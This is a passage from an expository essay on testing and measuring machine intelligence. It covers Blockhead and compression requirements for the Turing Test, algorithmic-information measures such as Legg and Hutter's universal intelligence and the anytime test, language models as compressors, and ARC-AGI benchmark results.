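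| Test | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eysenck, eight tests | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 |

The average person scores about 100, so the program came close. But Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them. For example, one puzzle asks for two letters that complete a word beginning "wi" and start another ending in "nt" ("de" works, giving "wide" and "dent"). They had to retype it as "2-wi-nt". The program could continue sequences and complete words, but they had not yet implemented their methods for the other common types of question, including matrices, codes and compass directions. When the program couldn't accept a multiple-choice question as input, they gave it the average score for guessing.

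The overall average also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Eight of the twelve were Eysenck's, and the program averaged about 106 on those but about 78 on the other four. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on mathematics and patterns and badly on general knowledge and language, which is often the reverse of what people find easy.

They allow that some readers might call the program intelligent, but they also offer another explanation, which is that giving an IQ test takes little intelligence. The examiner reads out a list of questions with known answers and ignores earlier replies when asking the next one, whereas an interrogator in Turing's game can follow up on anything the machine writes. This second explanation seems better. The program also shows why Dowe and Hájek needed to keep the Turing Test in their proposal. Its rules for sequences are compact and work on new numbers,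 so it has a concise representation of a small subject, but nobody would think it intelligent on that basis.

### Tests of judging

Dowe and Hájek also suggest that if running a good Turing Test takes intelligence, then the ability to run one could itself be a test of intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe call the ordinary Turing Test TT0. To pass TT1, a machine must judge TT0 correctly, to pass TT2 it must judge TT1 correctly, and so on without end. They compare TT0 to writing a good academic paper, TT1 to being a good referee, and TT2 to serving on an editorial board, which has to choose good referees.

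They suppose that each test in the series is harder than the last. They also suggest that all of them could be run within Turing's original game, since an interrogator could ask the machine to judge a conversation or someone else's judgment of one.

The first step in the series is doubtful. A program might pick out machines by counting how often they use certain words, without being able to hold a conversation. People can also fail TT1, as Jones and Bergen's interrogators usually did against GPT-4.5 with its persona, and it would be odd to conclude that they lacked intelligence. A judge's accuracy depends on how good the machines are and on what the judge knows about them, so a TT1 result means little without that information.

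### Whether any real machine could be Blockhead

The compression requirement may be unnecessary if nobody could build the table. Block considered this objection himself. On a rough estimate, an hour's test might involve 100 sentences and allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

McDermott made a more careful estimate. He limited each of the interrogator's messages to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and still found about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at every turn. For 50 exchanges, he gives a total of about 10^17,500 nodes in the table, though his own figures multiply out to about 10^18,350. Either total far exceeds the number of Planck volumes (extremely small units of space) in the observable universe, which is about 10¹⁸⁵.

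Stuart Shieber, the critic of the Loebner Prize, instead calculated how long a test such a table could pass. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information. Conversation then carries about 17 bits a second, and every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. This gives a simple limit:

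longest test in seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

A store nearly 14 billion light years across, with one bit in every Planck volume, could cover a test of about 37 seconds. Making it ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the store, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more reasonable storage density could cover 5.6 seconds. Shieber remarks in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a test of a few seconds is "no Turing Test at all".

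Block answered the objection about size by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, and a single imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. He added that if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, the machine's whole lookup table might fit inside a head.

Block's reply works against anyone who thinks that nothing unintelligent could pass the test, and Dowe and Hájek's extra requirement fixes a real weakness in that view. Oppy and Dowe need the requirement much less, because they treat a pass only as strong evidence. The chance that a machine taking the test is Blockhead is effectively zero, so ruling it out barely changes the odds that the machine is intelligent.

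A program that relies on tricks is a more realistic worry. Block suggested that a small table combined with ELIZA's methods might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things in a long conversation. McDermott answered that nobody had made a realistic proposal for such a program and that anyone who believed in it should produce one.

A size requirement would not stop a program of this kind. The version of ELIZA that Block describes took only 200 lines of code because it contained almost nothing about the subjects people discussed with it. Dowe and Hájek's wording is better than McDermott's paraphrase here, since they want a compressed representation of the subject and not merely a small program. But deciding what a program represents is much harder than measuring its size.

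### Whether a table could be intelligent

McDermott also challenges the assumption that Blockhead would be unintelligent. He supposes that a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind is intelligent. Programmers often speed up software by replacing a loop with several copies of the instructions inside it. McDermott makes changes of this kind to the Bertha program on an absurd scale. He gives it a separate branch for every message the interrogator might type, works out the reply in each branch beforehand, and repeats this for every later turn. The process eventually ends because the test lasts only an hour, and the resulting program is equivalent to Block's table.

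None of these steps changes the program's replies. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table. The argument also answers Block's complaint that the programmers did all the thinking, because a mechanical procedure derives the replies from the model and nobody has to write them.

If McDermott is right, a machine could be intelligent without compressing anything, and Dowe and Hájek would be wrong to fail it. But the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove that nothing changes along the way. McDermott himself points out that by the end the program no longer needs its store of beliefs, because every effect those beliefs could have on the conversation is already in the table.

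The adding machines show why this could matter. Someone could run the short program a million times, write the answers in a table and throw the program away. The table would be just as accurate for numbers up to 999, but it couldn't be used to add 1,000 and 1. Similarly, McDermott's table contains no replies for after the hour is up, while the original Bertha could keep talking. McDermott's argument is a good reason not to treat Blockhead's stupidity as obvious, but it doesn't show that the table has kept everything that made the original intelligent.

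### How much compression, and who checks

The requirement as Sanghi and Dowe quote it sets no threshold for compression. The schoolchild's 100 sums and carrying rule surely count as a compressed representation of addition, and a table cut in half surely doesn't, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them. Drawing it is harder still for a subject like politics or friendship, because nobody knows how short a good representation could be.

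The requirement also shouldn't penalise an intelligent agent for storing things wastefully. Someone with an extraordinary memory might know the whole table of sums by heart and also know how to add. Keeping several copies of the same knowledge can protect against damage or save time. Dowe and Hájek's wording allows for this if it means only that the agent must have a concise representation somewhere, whatever else it stores. An inspector would have to find that representation, which is feasible in 960 lines of Perl but would be far harder in a brain, or in Block's Martians, whose minds might not organise knowledge in a way we would recognise.

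A more practical check is to give the machine new cases. If it can add 1,000 and 1, it probably has a rule for adding. But this is a test of behaviour, and a skilled interrogator could do it in an ordinary Turing Test. Shieber similarly argued in 2006 that the test itself can show whether a machine meets the extra conditions critics want to add. If so, the requirement may be useful in practice mainly as advice to interrogators to ask questions that no one could have prepared for.

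### One theory or a mixture of theories

Dowe later specified the kind of compression he meant. Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011), in *Compression and intelligence*, warn against a "naive view" that simply equates intelligence with compression. They prefer the two-part messages of MML, which state one theory and then the data, to one-part codes, which never commit to a theory. The one-part codes they mainly have in mind are based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which averages over all available theories and gives more weight to the more probable ones.

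The one-part code usually compresses better. Suppose two theories each have a prior probability of 1/2, and they give the data probabilities of 1/8 and 1/16. A two-part message using the first theory takes one bit for the theory and three for the data, or four in total. A one-part message that averages the two theories gives the data a probability of 3/32 and takes only about 3.4 bits. So an agent that cared only about message length would choose the mixture.

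Dowe and colleagues argue that two-part compression is more natural and effective for agents with limited resources, and much more appropriate for agents that cooperate. An agent with little time can work with one theory more easily than with a mixture of all of them, and it can tell a partner what the theory is. This plausibly explains why people value explanations, but requiring two-part compression for intelligence is more doubtful, because an agent that predicted everything from a mixture might outperform one that had settled on a single theory.

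## Measuring intelligence with algorithmic information theory

Dowe and Hájek's compression requirement gives only a yes-or-no answer. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, worked independently on a similar idea in the late 1990s but wanted a score. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), he and Dowe complain that the Turing Test measures humanity instead of intelligence, gives no score and needs a human judge. Their alternative uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it.

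### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer produce it:

K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

U is the reference machine, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, since no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it.

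Nobody can compute K in general. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit, but proving that no shorter program prints x requires knowing what all the shorter programs print. Some of them run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every program that never stops. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids this problem by adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For example, the total for a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps is 20 + 10 = 30. Anyone who has found that program can abandon a 15-bit program after 32,768 steps, because its total has then also reached 30. The search therefore always ends, though it may take a very long time.

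Complexity also depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any universal machine can simulate any other, so their values for K differ by at most the length of the simulator. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters for the trillion coin tosses, but it matters a great deal for the fairly short objects that a practical intelligence test has to use.

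### Hernández-Orallo's C-test

Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which he introduced in 1998 with Neus Minaya-Collado, looks like part of an IQ test. The subject has to continue a sequence of letters, but a computer generates the sequences and Kt measures their difficulty. This one has a complexity of 12:

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The answer is g. The letters in the even places run a, c, e, g, and those in the odd places run backwards through the alphabet: a, z, y, x.

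Many sequences have more than one defensible continuation. Hernández-Orallo therefore kept only those whose shortest pattern explains every letter and has no alternative of similar complexity. The right answer then depends less on the examiner's taste and on the choice of reference machine. People's scores on the test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test.

Sanghi and Dowe's simple, specialised IQ-test program then did reasonably well on questions of this type. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measures only part of intelligence. It requires a subject to find patterns but not to plan, because the subject's answers don't affect later questions.

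### Mahoney's case for compressing text

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matthew Mahoney of the Florida Institute of Technology proposed scoring machines by how well they compress ordinary English. The better a compressor predicts the next letter, the smaller the file it produces. Mahoney thought prediction takes much the same knowledge as conversation. Someone who can answer "What are roses?" can also guess how a sentence beginning "Roses are" will continue.

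He also argued that optimal compression is harder than winning Turing's game. Suppose 70 percent of people answer a certain question with "yes" and 30 percent with "no". A machine that always answers "yes" will seem more typical than a real person to a judge who knows these figures. A compressor that assumed everyone says "yes" could not encode a "no". The lowest achievable average is 0.88 bits per answer, and a compressor reaches it only by using the true probabilities. A machine with a distorted model of human conversation could therefore win the game but not compress optimally. The argument is weaker for long games, since an alert judge might notice a player who always gives the typical answer.

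Experiments in which people guessed the next letter had put the information in English text, reduced to letters and spaces, at no more than 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney tried seven compression programs, and the best needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 for Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. He then swapped letters, words or phrases in the books and concluded from the effect on file size that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning. His benchmark later contributed to the Hutter Prize, which has rewarded better compression of Wikipedia text since 2006.

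### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extended the approach from prediction to action. In their framework, an agent repeatedly receives an observation and a reward from its environment and responds with an action. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

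- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π (pi).
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that use Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

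The measure scores narrow machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it could do nothing in almost any environment other than chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it could learn a little in almost any environment.

A toy case with three environments shows how the weights work. Agent A gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while agent B does the reverse.

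| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.16** |

Agent A wins although B succeeds in twice as many environments, including the most complex. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object to this, estimating that environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95 percent of the total weight, leaving 5 percent for all the more interesting ones. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all levels.

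The choice of reference machine could also reverse the result. If another machine gave the first environment a complexity of 5 and the third a complexity of 2, A would score 0.03 and B 0.375. Legg and Hutter say the difference between reasonable machines is small, but a difference of even three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight.

In the measure's defence, an agent like B would be unusual, because agents that can handle complex environments can normally handle simple ones too. The weights are a bigger problem when two capable agents both do well in simple environments. With one environment at each level of complexity, all the environments above 20 bits together would contribute only about a millionth of the score. Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out environments below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that nobody knows where to set the minimum and that the easy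 environments are needed to test weak subjects.

### The anytime test

The definition of universal intelligence can't be used as a test because it requires infinitely many environments, unlimited time in each, and a quantity that nobody can compute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to design a test that could measure any subject, however clever or fast, and that an examiner could stop at any moment. More time would make the score more accurate.

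They begin by requiring each environment to be discriminative, meaning that the subject can always affect its future rewards. This excludes environments that give the same rewards whatever the subject does, as well as traps from which no action can improve the rewards. Mistakes may be irreversible as long as later choices still affect the rewards. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses, but an examiner could fix that by giving more points for losing slowly.

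Environments must also be balanced. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a subject that acts at random gets zero on average. If all rewards were positive, even a random subject would build up a high total by acting often enough. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and a robot presses a button for one cell. It gains a point for the white ball and loses one for the black. Always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average and always pressing either of the others earns −0.25, so random pressing averages zero.

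Finally, environments must react quickly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. They consider only a fixed number of interactions, which makes this measure computable. The test then runs in a loop:

1. Set the complexity to 1 and the time slot to one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment of about that complexity and let the subject act in it until the slot ends.
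3. Calculate the subject's average reward, r.
4. Multiply the complexity by 1 + r/2 and the time slot by 1.5.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop and report the average of all the values of r.

A subject at complexity 8 that averages 0.5 moves up to 10, while one that averages −0.5 drops to 6. The loop therefore adjusts complexity towards the level that suits the subject, which removes the need to choose between simple and complex environments. A program could fail deliberately to return to easy environments, but the drop in complexity is proportional to its losses, which count towards its score.

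Because the time slots grow, the same test can assess both a fast program and a slow animal. A person can do nothing in a microsecond, but after 34 rounds, which take only two seconds in total, the slots are about a second long. Speed matters most if the examiner stops early. A subject could also act at random until it got lucky and then stop, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe discount rewards when a subject goes idle. If it takes ten actions in the first half of a slot and none in the second half, only the first five count. They left open how long the test would need to assess a person or an ape reliably.

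### Trials on people and a learning algorithm

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their colleagues built and tried a simplified version in a Spanish research project called anYnt. The project ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page. In their prototype, the subject moves around a set of cells joined by randomly chosen one-way links. Two characters called Good and Evil follow the same repeating pattern of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, and the subject has to work out which is which. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that they avoided an ordinary two-dimensional grid because people and many animals are naturally good at navigating one.

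In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave this test to 20 doctoral students and university staff and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation from past rewards. Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves, and took a person about 20 minutes.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
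| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Both the people and the Q-learning algorithm did worse in more complex environments, as they should. The algorithm scored slightly higher than the people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). This ranking is implausible, and the experimenters did not accept it either, remarking that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent".

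Several features of the trial favoured the algorithm. The experimenters had chosen the algorithm's settings by trying 400 combinations, while people could not apply what they learned in one exercise to the next. Good and Evil never reacted to anything, so the subject only had to discover a fixed pattern. The experimenters mainly suspected the universal distribution, which makes very simple patterns common and rich interaction rare. Their result therefore supports the earlier objection to Legg and Hutter's weights. It is weaker evidence about the anytime test itself, because the prototype had a fixed length and did not adapt its difficulty to the subject.

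The test's results made more sense when all the subjects were programs. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning with a random agent, an agent that followed Good whenever it was nearby, and an "oracle" that knew Good's next move. After 10,000 moves in one eight-cell environment, the random agent averaged about zero, the follower a little under 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Across 300 environments, only Q-learning's rewards fell clearly as complexity rose. This would be expected if complexity reflects how hard a pattern is to learn, because Q-learning was the only one of the four that learned.

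### Language models as compressors

Mahoney's proposal became much more relevant once language models appeared. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a standard coding method can use those probabilities to compress text. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) splits the usual score, bits per character, into the average number of bits per token and the number of tokens per character. This allows researchers to compare models that divide text differently.

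*Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that the common program gzip compresses Wikipedia text to 2.58 bits per byte, while methods based on the type of neural network used in language models compress it to 0.85, about a tenth of its original size. This is below the 1.3 bits that Mahoney cited from experiments on people, although the texts and character sets were different.

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) summarises research connecting compression with ability. In 2024, Delétang and colleagues showed how to treat language models as compressors, and Huang and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between compression and performance on other tasks. Researchers now also use compression to choose training data, according to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026).

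One objection is that good compression may mostly reflect a model's size. *Compression Hacking* (2025) supports this for a related measure, how compactly a model's internal representations are arranged, which had a correlation of 0.935 with model size. A refined version of the measure had a correlation of only 0.430 with size, but still 0.917 with ability across different types of model. So size does not explain everything, and larger models are usually more capable anyway.

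Another reply is to count the model as part of the message, as minimum message length requires. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia. This is a harsh standard for a model that people use for many other things. Prequential coding avoids sending the model. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and both train it on each piece of text after it arrives, so the length of the message reflects how quickly the model learns.

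A model may also compress a text well because it saw the text in training. Someone who has memorised *Alice in Wonderland* can predict every word of it without being good at English. Testing on text written after the model's training ended largely solves this problem, though new writing still repeats a lot of old material.

The objection that prediction is not action is harder to answer. A model could predict a chess commentary very well and still play badly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a partial reply, that good prediction already requires memory and some deduction, but they accept that acting also takes planning. *Agentic System as Compressor* extends the measurement to whole systems, including a model's tools and its ability to search and check its work. A better system needs fewer bits of help to produce an acceptable result. This covers more than prediction, but it requires someone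 or something to judge what is acceptable.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the knowledge and experience a system started with. He also expressed this definition in terms of algorithmic information theory. He considered a skill poor evidence of intelligence if it came from built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, scores an agent by its rewards, however much knowledge its designers built in.

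Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, consists of visual puzzles that the test-taker has not seen before. In its first two versions, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tackled these puzzles without a neural network, by searching for the programs that best compress the examples. Their system solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, which is impressive at that price, but the best systems now score far higher. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that Yi-Chia Chen's system won this year's competition with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, up from last year's winning score of 24.03 percent.

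ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the anYnt tests. The test-taker enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the test-taker needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 at first separated people from machines clearly, which the anYnt prototype had failed to do. But ARC-AGI-3's designers built its games by hand around basic knowledge that people share and checked their difficulty on human players, whereas the anYnt researchers had tried to avoid favouring any species. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good for comparing machines with people, but a poor candidate for a universal test.

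The gap closed within months. The table gives scores from September and December 2026.

| System | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes, while a provider adapter also preserves its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure a model together with the software around it, and much of the remaining gap in the standard set-up seems to come from poor memory.

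Greg Kamradt, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The model summarised each game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of what was happening. This looks much like the concise representation Dowe and Hájek wanted, and in this case people could read it.

But counting actions covers only part of Chollet's definition. A person and a model may need the same number of moves to learn a game, but the model has already trained on far more text than anyone could read. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about the first ARC-AGI test, where leading models came close to human scores, but with an estimated 20 to 40 times the effort and training that outsiders could not inspect. GPT-6 Astra is clearly efficient at learning these games, but nobody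 can calculate its efficiency in Chollet's full sense without knowing what it learned beforehand.
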